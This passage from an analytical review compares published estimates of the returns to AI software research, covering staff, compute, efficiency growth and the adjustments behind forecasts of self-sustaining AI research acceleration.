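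Small experiments may also find the wrong improvements. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson reports research at the University of Chicago's XLab which found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. This fits the evidence that the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run.

### Paying for AI researchers

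Laboratories now also use compute to run AI systems that write code, start experiments and interpret the results. Cunningham and colleagues therefore add a third term to the index for this inference, equal to its share of spending multiplied by its growth rate. They report that no company has published that share.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement of a new model, comes closest to giving a figure. Over the previous six months, the share of the company's research compute devoted to internal coding inference grew 100-fold. Token use by its AI agents, including those in departments such as sales and finance, grew about 22-fold. OpenAI notes that these figures measure adoption, not research progress.

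Coding inference used at most 1% of OpenAI's research compute at the start of 2026, because its share then grew 100-fold and cannot exceed 100%. Omitting it therefore makes very little difference to input series that stop in 2024 or 2025, at least for OpenAI. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI systems did no research before 2025. They considered 2024 a borderline case, but excluding it did not change their main results.

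The effect on newer series depends on the level of AI agents' share of research compute, which OpenAI did not give. A rise from 0.01% to 1% would hardly matter, but a rise from 0.5% to 50% would transform how the company does research. Even then, moving chips from experiments to AI agents does not by itself raise the combined index. A laboratory that minimises costs moves chips until an extra hour of chip time is worth the same in both uses, so the last hour moved loses as much from experiments as it adds through agents.

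Research input grows faster than the chip count because each chip-hour of inference produces more useful work as models improve. If a laboratory spends 10% of its research budget on inference, and the work it gets per unit of computation triples each year, this adds 0.11 log points to annual input growth. In the OpenAI example, input growth would rise from 1.15 to 1.26, and *r* would fall from 0.96 to 0.87. If inference took only 1% of the budget, the change would be too small to notice.

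The share of research spending that goes to inference also limits how much research a better model can add. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' formulas, the elasticity of research effort to AI capabilities is this share multiplied by a constant, γ, which measures how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if one extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raised research effort by about 15%. Estimates from 2023 imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3, so inference would have to take at least half of all research spending to reach that threshold. They consider those estimates of γ out of date, and a higher γ would lower the required share.

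Staff counts leave out AI agents, so they make estimates of *r* too high if agents do a rising share of the research. Total research compute includes the agents' chips but does not capture the improvement in what each chip can do. To correct either series, outsiders would need to know how much each laboratory spends on inference for research and how quickly the value of that inference has risen.

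## Estimates for language models

Since 2025, researchers have published four estimates of *r* for language models. Three are within 7% of the threshold of 1, and the other is nearly twice as high. Ho and Whitfill made two, one from paper counts and one from OpenAI's staff and compute. Cunningham and colleagues used rough growth rates for the leading laboratories, and Tadepalli compared staff growth with a measure of efficiency that gives most weight to inference. The table gives growth rates in log points per year.

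| Measure of research input | Input growth | Efficiency growth | *r* | Published range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on language and deep learning | about 0.55 | about 1.05 | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 (90%) |
| OpenAI's staff and compute | 1.15 | 1.1 | 0.96 | none |
| Laboratory staff and AI chips, rounded | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.0 | none |
| Laboratory staff | 0.86 | 0.92 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 (95%) |

### Ho and Whitfill's count of papers

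Ho and Whitfill combined yearly counts of papers with a single average growth rate for training efficiency. They took the rate from existing studies, whose data mostly end in 2023. They used the Bayesian method that Erdil and colleagues had applied to vision and reinforcement learning.

The same method gives 1.26 for computer vision, with a 90% range from 0.73 to 2.09. Erdil and colleagues had found 1.44 by counting authors. The most likely reason for the difference is that the number of papers grew faster than the number of authors.

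Erdil and colleagues' Bayesian medians for vision and reinforcement learning were within 5% of the growth-rate ratio. If the same is true for language models, the number of papers grew by 0.52 to 0.58 log points (about 1.7-fold) a year. The table's figure of 0.55 comes from this inference.

This is the only one of the four estimates whose whole range lies above 1. However, the range leaves out uncertainty in the growth rate of efficiency, which the regression on published language models put between 1.8-fold and 6.3-fold a year. If the two sources of error are independent, including both lowers the bottom of the range from 1.07 to about 0.9.

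The paper counts have nevertheless been influential. Chan and colleagues quote Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r* for three subfields of AI, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that if *r* stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The range excludes Ho and Whitfill's lower estimate, which counts compute.

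### Why the same authors also get 0.96

For their other estimate, Ho and Whitfill divided efficiency growth of 1.1 by the growth of OpenAI's combined staff and compute since November 2022. This gave 0.96, compared with 1.89 when they measured input by the number of papers. Efficiency growth was nearly the same in both estimates, so almost the whole gap arises because OpenAI's combined input grew about twice as fast as the number of papers.

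We can split the gap by changing one thing at a time. Replacing papers with OpenAI's staff lowers *r* from 1.89 to 1.29, and adding compute lowers it further to 0.96. On a logarithmic scale, the switch from a whole field to one company accounts for 56% of the gap and adding compute accounts for 44%.

The two estimates are probably biased in opposite directions. The paper count makes *r* too high because it misses compute and unpublished work at companies, while the OpenAI figure omits research done elsewhere. Ho and Whitfill expect academic staff and compute to have grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would slow the growth of input and raise *r*. They point out that universities now own a smaller share of large computing clusters and produce a smaller share of notable models. They could not make the correction because nobody has good data on how much compute academic researchers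 have used over the years.

The OpenAI estimate is also so close to the threshold of 1 that small errors could move it to the other side. Efficiency growth of 3.0-fold a year gives 0.96, and growth of 3.2-fold would give 1. No study is precise enough to distinguish these two rates. The estimate divides efficiency growth across the whole field, mostly before 2024, by input growth at one company from 2022 to 2025.

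Ho and Whitfill doubt that either number would still apply if the research workforce grew explosively. The Jones equation sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so it implies that infinitely many excellent researchers would produce infinite progress in five minutes. In reality, they would have to wait for their experiments to finish. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version of the equation in which the current state of the software limits how much extra researchers can add at once. His version seems more realistic but is harder to estimate from the available data.

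### Cunningham and colleagues: everything triples

Cunningham and colleagues assume that training efficiency, staff and compute all triple each year. Because staff and compute grow at the same rate, their weighted average growth rate is ln 3 whatever the weights, and *r* is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. The estimate therefore doesn't depend on how the laboratories divide their research spending, which nobody outside them knows.

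They describe the calibration as "very rough", with good reason. In the regression, efficiency grew 2.7-fold a year, which they round up to threefold. Without the rounding, *r* would be 0.90. They also assume that staff grew threefold a year, which is the top of the range they cite. If staff only doubled each year and compute made up two thirds of research spending, *r* would be 1.14. Their compute figure comes from an estimate that the world's total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, but the compute that laboratories use for experiments may have grown at a different rate.

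The choice of efficiency study affects *r* more than any of this. Among the studies they list, the slowest rate of efficiency improvement is 1.5-fold a year, for small training runs, and the fastest is tenfold a year, for all stages of training together. With input tripling each year, these rates give *r* values of 0.37 and 2.1.

They also leave AI agents out of the input, assuming that running agents still took a small share of research spending despite the 100-fold rise in coding agents' share of OpenAI's research compute. They justify this partly by pointing out that the efficiency estimate dates from 2024, before agents did much research. Although the study came out in September 2026, its result is best read as describing the years when people did nearly all of the work.

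To replace these guesses, they want companies to publish staff numbers, total research spending and the compute used to train each model since 2024, including the stages after pre-training. The compute data would improve the estimate of efficiency growth. They also ask for yearly spending on experiments and on AI agents that do research, broken down by research area. Growth in total spending, adjusted for input prices, should match the weighted average growth of staff, experiments and agents, so researchers could check the figures against one another.

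Like Ho and Whitfill, they would welcome randomised experiments in which teams get different amounts of labour and compute. Since these are expensive, they suggest using AI agents in place of the human labour. As a cheaper option, they propose a survey asking research managers about progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both.

The answers to this survey could reveal the compute share without the assumption that companies minimise costs. Suppose managers expect progress to be 1.15 times as fast with twice the researchers, 1.32 times as fast with twice the compute, and 1.52 times as fast with both. If research input is a Cobb–Douglas function with compute share *s*, these factors correspond to

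$$2^{\lambda(1-s)} = 1.15, \qquad 2^{\lambda s} = 1.32, \qquad 2^{\lambda} = 1.52$$

so λ is about 0.6 and *s* is about two thirds. The third answer also tests the function, because it should equal the product of the other two. If managers expected much more than that from doubling both, labour and compute would be complements.

The wider condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that the product of three factors exceeds 1: *r*, the response of research effort to AI capabilities, and the response of capabilities to training efficiency. Assuming an *r* of 1, their threshold is 15% more research effort per point on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The 9% they infer from reported productivity gains is below that threshold, but at an *r* of 2 the threshold would fall below 8%.

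### Tadepalli: staff growth and the cost of running models

Tadepalli divides pooled efficiency growth of 0.92 by staff growth of 0.86 to get the published *r* of 1.07. The pool gives half its weight to a price-based estimate of inference efficiency and half to three training rates. The price-based estimate alone, at 1.17, would give an *r* of 1.36, but it covers only a few open-weight models over about a year and a half. The pooled *r* is lower mostly because of the training rate of 0.09, which counts only progress that does not depend on scale. Without that rate, and with the other weights kept in proportion, *r* is 1.26.

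The margin of error comes from 200,000 simulated draws. In each one, Tadepalli picks an efficiency growth rate from a distribution centred on 0.92 and an input growth rate between 0.64 and 1.15. The top of the input range is Ho and Whitfill's figure for staff and compute combined, and Tadepalli chose the bottom to make the range symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. *r* exceeds 1 in 56% of the draws and lies between 0.45 and 2.52 in 95% of them.

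The range is too narrow at the bottom because Tadepalli's efficiency distribution does not widen when the sources disagree. Its spread is the weighted average of the sources' margins of error, so a rate of 0.09 almost never comes up in the simulation, even though the source that reports it has a sixth of the weight. We could instead pick one source at random for each draw, using the same weights, and then draw from that source's range. The 95% range for *r* would then run from below 0.1 to about 3. The share of draws above 1 would barely change, at around 57%.

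Tadepalli's main estimate leaves out experiment compute, because the model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers. With input growth of 1.15, which counts both experiments and staff, *r* falls to 0.80. The comparison with Ho and Whitfill's 0.96 is therefore less reassuring than it looks. Tadepalli has slower growth in both efficiency and inputs, and these differences partly cancel.

Acceleration in this model also requires AI systems to take over human research tasks quickly enough, so Tadepalli estimates a separate return for capability. The estimate starts from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes with 50% success. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software. Using the lengths of METR's test tasks as a guide to AI research, Tadepalli estimates that each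 doubling automates about 60% of the work that only humans can still do.

The resulting capability return is 3.45, with a 95% range from 0.60 to 8.22. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% figure as the probability of a software intelligence explosion. The figure depends on treating METR's tasks as a sample of AI research, but those tasks have automatic scoring and clearly defined goals, which much research lacks.

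The growth rates also come from different periods, which Tadepalli acknowledges. Staff growth is measured from late 2022, while the price data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and the training studies cover roughly the decade before 2023. A consistent estimate would divide the rate of efficiency gains in the 2010s by the growth rate of the research workforce that produced them. The price data overlap better with the staff data, but improvements that made models cheaper in 2024 may have come from research done before the measurement began.

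### Whether growth was steady

All of these estimates depend on the assumption of balanced growth. The three ratios require it, and the Bayesian calculation uses a prior that favours it. Cunningham and colleagues consider it a reasonable approximation for the past, because algorithmic progress has been fairly smooth, but they do not expect it to hold once AI starts to speed up research.

Language models have one advantage over chess for this kind of estimate, because their research input grows much faster. With a λ of 0.4, similar to the value for Stockfish, and input growth of 1.15 a year, a departure from balanced growth shrinks at a rate of 46% a year. About three quarters of it would disappear within three years, whereas Stockfish's departure shrank by only 9% a year. The advantage lasts only while input grows steadily and no sudden breakthrough disturbs the trend.

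Reasoning models were probably such a breakthrough, since capabilities began to improve faster around the time they appeared. Epoch AI cautions that the speedup may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check than those in programming and mathematics.

The effect of reasoning models on *r* depends on how long a period the data cover. If their arrival was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, it adds 0.21 log points a year to an eleven-year average and 1.15 to a two-year average. Adding 1.15 to the numerator of Ho and Whitfill's OpenAI estimate would raise *r* from 0.96 to about 2. Researchers who used that figure would be assuming that a breakthrough of this size happens every two years. Researchers who use the older efficiency data, which end in 2023, leave the breakthrough out altogether.

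AI agents cause a different problem because they change the input. The best evidence on their effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup. They tentatively attribute 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

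The doubling is uncertain. Lorica reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and a factor of only 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that its researchers found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the result in detail.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. Almost all of the acceleration therefore came after the period covered by the data behind the four estimates of *r*. It does not distort the estimates, but it makes their growth rates a poor guide to the present. If software had contributed about half of earlier improvement and compute kept growing at the same rate, software progress would need to be almost three times as fast to double the overall pace.

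Repeating the old calculation with newer data would not give the right answer either. Suppose that λ and β are both 0.6, so the true *r* is 1, and that efficiency and input both grow by 1.15 log points a year. AI agents then start contributing to the research, and true research input grows by 2.3 log points a year, while staff and compute still grow by 1.15. Under the Jones equation, efficiency grows by an average of 1.52 over the next year. Dividing this by the growth in staff and compute alone gives 1.32, which is too high because the input omits the agents' work. Dividing it by the growth in all research input gives 0.66, which is too low because efficiency growth has not yet caught up with the faster input growth.

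If the agents' contribution kept growing at the same rate, the complete measure would come close to the true value of 1 after about three years. The ratio based on staff and compute would approach 2.

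## Why the estimates spread so widely

Published values of *r* for software run from about 0.8 to 4. Some of this spread may reflect real differences in how much technologies such as chess engines and SAT solvers gain from research, but estimates for language models alone run from 0.96 to 1.89. Much of the spread comes from researchers' choices about what to measure, and some comes from the adjustments they make before applying historical values to research done by AI systems.

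The table adds four values to the estimates from earlier sections. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson proposed two of them in a March 2025 paper for Forethought. The third comes from Davidson's follow-up with Thomas Houlden, also for Forethought, and the fourth is the default in *GATE*.

| Source | Software | Measure of efficiency | Measure of research input | *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess engines | Playing time | Tests | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
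| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | Running time | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | Training | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Training | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Experience needed | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers | Running time | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
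| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Training | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Training | OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | none |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | Training | Laboratory staff and chips | 1.0 | none |
| Tadepalli | Language models | Inference and training, pooled | Laboratory staff | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Eth and Davidson | Algorithms in general | Running time on large problems | Programmers and graduates | about 4 | none |
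| Eth and Davidson | AI software | Efficiency and capability | Research effort | none | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software | Efficiency and capability | Research effort | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| *GATE* | AI software | Computation saved | Research spending | 1.25 | none |

Several of these values rely on the same evidence. Erdil and Besiroglu's nine-month doubling time for computer vision underlies Erdil and colleagues' estimate for that field, which both Forethought papers build on. The doubling time also supplies a sixth of Tadepalli's pooled efficiency rate. An error in it would affect all of these estimates, so agreement among them is not independent confirmation.

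The estimate of about 4 for algorithms in general is the least reliable in the table. Eth and Davidson took the median rate of improvement across many classes of algorithms, 28% a year on large problems, and divided it by the growth of programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States, roughly 7% a year. But close to half of the classes hardly improved, and the median rate is near the slow end of those that did. If a few more classes had failed to improve, the median would have been close to zero, and so would *r*. Eth and Davidson call their assumptions questionable.

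### Changing one choice at a time

The next table uses Tadepalli's figure for laboratory staff growth, 0.86 log points a year, as a convenient baseline and changes only the measure of efficiency.

| Measure of efficiency | Log points per year | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, scale-independent part only | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Pre-training, retrained designs | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Tadepalli's pooled rate | 0.92 | 1.07 |
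| Pre-training, regression | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Inference, prices at a fixed score | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Forethought's judgement, including post-training | 1.39 | 1.6 |
| All training stages, sixfold a year | 1.79 | 2.1 |
| All training stages, tenfold a year | 2.30 | 2.7 |
| Forethought's judgement, including capability | 2.77 | 3.2 |

The break-even rate is 0.86 log points a year, or a 2.4-fold annual increase. The highest and lowest estimates of *r* differ by a factor of about 30, mostly because they describe different things. The highest comes from Davidson and Houlden, who started from Epoch AI's doubling times of eight or nine months for training efficiency. They shortened these to six months to allow for post-training, then to three months because they think a better model is worth more than extra copies of the old one.

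Now keep efficiency growth at 0.92 and change only the research input.

| Measure of research input | Log points per year | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 0.207 | 4.4 |
| Papers on language and deep learning | 0.55 | 1.7 |
| Laboratory staff, if it doubles each year | 0.69 | 1.3 |
| Laboratory staff, Tadepalli's figure | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| OpenAI's staff and compute | 1.15 | 0.80 |
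| The same, allowing for cheaper hardware | 1.33 | 0.69 |

The input measure changes *r* by a factor of six, much less than the efficiency measure does. But most of the difference between the two tables comes from a few extreme rows. The efficiency measures differ by a factor of three without the scale-independent rate and the rate that includes capability, and the input measures differ by a factor of 2.4 without the sector-wide staff count.

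Combining every row of one table with every row of the other would give values from 0.07 to 13, but many of these combinations make no sense. The numerator should measure the efficiency gains produced by the staff and compute in the denominator. A laboratory's total staff and compute also produce its post-training improvements, so dividing pre-training progress by them, as Ho and Whitfill did to get 0.96, omits part of the output. Dividing the three published rates for all training stages by the same input growth of 1.15 gives an *r* of 1.1, 1.6 or 2.0. These values are also imperfect, because the newest rates include the jump from reasoning models.

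### Different methods on the same data

The choice of statistical method usually matters less. For the American economy, the growth-rate ratio gives 0.27, Bloom and colleagues' variant gives 0.32, and maximum likelihood gives 0.25. For the four fields with only one growth rate, the ratio differs from the Bayesian median by 1% for vision and 5% for reinforcement learning, and is 18% higher for SAT solvers and 40% higher for linear programming.

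The gap is wider in fields where research input grows more slowly, because a single growth rate then constrains *r* less and the prior has more influence. Input growth ranges from 0.64 log points a year for vision to 0.073 for linear programming. Chess engines are the only case where the published methods give estimates on opposite sides of the threshold. Nobody has fitted the Jones equation to a detailed record of language models, so we don't know whether they would be a second case.

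The method also affects λ and β, and therefore how fast progress is predicted to accelerate. Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's Bayesian estimates for three fields and got a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values and a first doubling of 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after 17 months. A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe because researchers duplicate each other's work. With a λ of 0.6, the value that Davidson and Houlden use, and the same *r* of 1.39, the tenfold speed-up takes about three years and requires software to become nearly a million times as efficient, compared with about 370 times in the original calculation.

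### Which unknown matters most

Tadepalli calculated how much learning the true value of one input would reduce the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion occurs. An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulated draws. The calculation fixes one input, measures how much the outcome still varies, and averages that remaining variation over the input's possible values.

| What someone learns | Uncertainty removed |
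|---|---|
| Efficiency growth | 45% |
| Research input growth | 11% |
| Any one of the four other inputs | 2% or less |
| Everything except efficiency growth | 24% |

An explosion occurs in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, but in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The shares of uncertainty explained by individual variables add up to only about 61%, because the rest depends on combinations of variables. For example, if efficiency grows very slowly, learning how fast research input grows doesn't change the prediction.

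This ranking depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency growth has a standard deviation of 0.40, while the range for input growth, 0.64 to 1.15, implies only 0.17. If that range started at the sector-wide figure of 0.207, the standard deviation of input growth would be 0.50. Input growth would then contribute more than efficiency growth to the uncertainty in *r*, and the median *r* would rise from 1.07 to 1.9.

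Even with perfect records, it would also be hard to establish a single rate of efficiency growth. The sources disagree partly because they define efficiency differently, and collecting more data would not resolve which definition suits automated research. Tadepalli's model also leaves out experiment compute, so the breakdown does not include the uncertainty that experiment compute would add.

### Forethought's adjustments

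Eth and Davidson started from the estimates for individual fields, giving computer vision the most weight. They argued that post-training methods and faster thinking multiply the gains from better training algorithms, and that this could as much as double *r*. New capabilities could plausibly double it again. Doubling the vision estimate of 1.4 twice would give 5.6, but they settled on a range of 1 to 4. They then halved this to between 0.5 and 2 because hardware would be fixed.

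Davidson and Houlden quantified each adjustment. The last column of the table shows how their final value of 1.2 would change if one adjustment had a different but still defensible size. The calculation scales the final reduction with *r*, as their model does.

| Step | Adjustment | *r* after the step | Basis | Final *r* with other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate for computer vision | none | 1.4 | Data | 0.7 to 1.6 |
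| Smarter AI systems as well as more of them | × 2 | 2.8 | Indirect data and judgement | 0.4 to 1.5 |
| Post-training | × 1.45 | 4 | Judgement | 0.8 to 1.7 |
| Fixed compute for experiments | × 0.75 | 3 | Judgement | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Fixed size of training runs | × 9/16 | 1.7 | Data open to another interpretation | 0.3 to 2.0 |
| Returns falling towards physical limits | − 0.5 | 1.2 | Mostly judgement | 0.9 to 1.4 |

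Five adjustments together lower the original estimate of 1.4 by only 14%, but changing any one of them is enough to move the result across the threshold. Changing the starting estimate can also move it across. Starting with the chess estimate would give 0.7, and starting with Ho and Whitfill's paper-based estimate for language models would give 1.6.

**Smarter AI systems.** Davidson and Houlden count software as having doubled when it improves research as much as doubling the number of AI researchers would. When a twofold gain in training efficiency is used to train a better model, small machine-learning experiments they cite suggest the improvement is worth about 1.7 doublings of the number of copies, while studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. They chose 2. METR's experiment with AI agents supports the view that quality matters more than quantity, since paying for more agent work soon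 stopped helping. But productivity differences between people may be a poor guide to differences between models.

Counting only the number of copies lowers the estimate. Davidson and Houlden note that a fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts the compute needed to run a model by a factor of only two to four. In an alternative calculation, they therefore cut the vision estimate from 1.4 to about 1, then raised it to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques such as distillation and storing numbers less precisely. Replacing the doubling in the main calculation with that cut would lower the final *r* to 0.4.

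Recent experience also suggests a factor well below 2. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the research gain per point of capability at 9%, against a threshold of 15%, which implies that a doubling of training efficiency has recently been equivalent to only about 0.6 doublings of research effort. But their estimate is for AI systems that assist human researchers, whereas Davidson and Houlden's factor applies after AI systems have replaced those researchers.

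**Post-training.** The vision estimate covers only the initial training of a network. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which individual post-training methods often improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, though only in particular domains. Davidson and Houlden chose a modest factor of 1.45 to account for post-training because such methods may soon run out if the underlying model stays the same. Their choice looks reasonable given later estimates, in which the three rates for all training stages are 1.3, 1.8 and 2.3 times the pre-training rate from the regression. However, developing these methods also took research, and raising efficiency growth without adding that research to the input makes *r* too high.

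Davidson and Houlden cut *r* by only a quarter, even though compute for experiments would stop growing. They argue that the most useful experiments are about as large as the leading training runs, and that the number of these experiments has not grown because the training runs have grown along with compute. Post-training research also depends less on large experiments.

Davidson and Houlden's own simulation seems to require a cut larger than one quarter. It gives researchers and experiment compute equal weight. If the two grew equally fast in the past, removing the growth of compute halves the return to labour and lowers *r* from 1.6 to 0.8. A cut of one quarter is right only if experiment compute grew a third as fast as the number of researchers. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI imply a cut of three quarters, which would leave *r* at 0.4. Davidson and Houlden could reply that raw compute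 is the wrong measure of experiments. If the number of useful experiments did not grow at all, no cut is needed and *r* stays at 1.6.

If hardware were fixed, training runs could not keep growing, and researchers would also stop gaining new algorithms that work only on ever larger machines. To estimate this loss, Davidson and Houlden divided the regression's nine-month doubling time for computer vision by the 16-month doubling time that Hernandez and Brown found at fixed accuracy.

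The gap between these figures probably has other causes, since the regression's doubling time is just as short at the accuracy that Hernandez and Brown used. Their comparison also held accuracy fixed while the training runs shrank, whereas in an explosion the runs would stay the same size and the models would improve.

Newer evidence from language models supports both low and high estimates. When Gundlach and colleagues retrained old designs, only 12% of progress, on a logarithmic scale, did not depend on size. Using 0.12 as the factor gives a final *r* of 0.3. But the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell almost as fast as the regression on language models predicts. If holding size fixed reduces progress by only 5%, the final *r* is 2.0.

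Physical limits prevent software from improving forever, so *r* must eventually reach zero. Davidson and Houlden assume that it falls by the same amount with every tenfold improvement. They place the limits about ten such improvements away and expect three of them by 2030, so *r* would lose three tenths of its initial value of 1.7 by then. There is good reason to expect some decline, since returns in most fields are lower than in software, but its speed is much less certain. Eth and Davidson cite estimates of about 7 for the historical returns to computer hardware research and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. They warn that both estimates may be too high, but hardware returns evidently stayed well above 1 through very large improvements.

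The distance to the limits is largely a guess. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first AI system able to automate AI research takes about 10<sup>28</sup> operations, compared with an estimated 10<sup>24</sup> for a human lifetime of learning. They then estimate how far human learning falls short of the best possible. The brain has perhaps 10<sup>14</sup> synapses but receives only about 10<sup>9</sup> pieces of data in 30 years, far fewer than a network of that size should get under the usual rule for language models. They add up several such considerations and get a distance of six to sixteen tenfold improvements. The final *r* would be 0.9 with the shorter distance and 1.4 with the longer one.

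Davidson and Houlden obtained their range of 0.4 to 3.6 by dividing and multiplying 1.2 by three, so it is a statement of belief, not a statistical interval. The range implies a probability of about 58% that *r* exceeds 1. Even if *r* starts above 1, acceleration is temporary in their model because *r* keeps falling. Starting from 1.2, it drops to 1 after a sixth of the distance to the limits. If eleven tenfold improvements remain, progress would begin to slow once software had improved about 70-fold.

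### The default in *GATE*

The *r* of 1.25 in *GATE* measures the return to total spending on software research, including people and experiments. *GATE* models the whole economy, with investment in chips continuing while software improves. In this model, doubling research spending eventually raises efficiency about 2.4-fold, but this does not imply the same gain from doubling the number of AI researchers on fixed hardware.

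Epoch AI based the default of 1.25 on Erdil and colleagues' estimates, which used the number of authors as the input, or the number of tests for chess. Spending on AI research has probably grown faster than the number of authors, because pay rose and laboratories bought more compute. If so, the return to spending is lower than the return to authors, and 1.25 may be too high for the equation that uses it. *GATE* also has a ceiling on software efficiency, so its returns decline as software approaches that ceiling.

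### Disagreements about the past and about automated research

Some of these disputes are about what happened. Records inside AI companies could show how fast efficiency improved in each stage of training, how many people worked on it and how much compute they used. Other disputes are about conditions that have never existed, such as research by millions of AI systems on a fixed stock of chips, and even a perfect historical record would leave many of them unresolved.

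Suppose that OpenAI's staff and compute together grew by 1.15 log points a year, with compute making up two thirds of research spending. A researcher who thinks efficiency grew by 0.99 log points a year would then estimate *r* at 0.86, while one who thinks it grew by 2.30 would estimate *r* at 2.0.

| How labour and compute combine | Condition for acceleration | Efficiency growth of 0.99 | Efficiency growth of 2.30 |
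|---|---|---|---|
| AI labour can replace compute | *r* above 1 | Slows | Accelerates |
| Budget shares stay constant | *r* above 3 | Slows | Slows |
| Compute limits what labour can add | β below 0 | Slows | Slows |

Better data on past efficiency would settle this disagreement only in the first case. In the other two, both researchers should expect progress on fixed hardware to slow, even though their estimates of *r* differ greatly. The third case assumes that better algorithms do not relieve the shortage of experiments. If they do, the answer again depends on the historical rates.

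Chan and colleagues add that historical returns might not carry over because economists have tested the Jones equation mainly on growth of a few percent a year. The software records cover much faster growth, since the number of authors in computer vision almost doubled every year. But those authors still had to read one another's papers, wait for experiments and train their successors. If a laboratory could multiply its research workforce a hundredfold in a few months, the delays between one result and the next might limit progress more than they did in the historical data.
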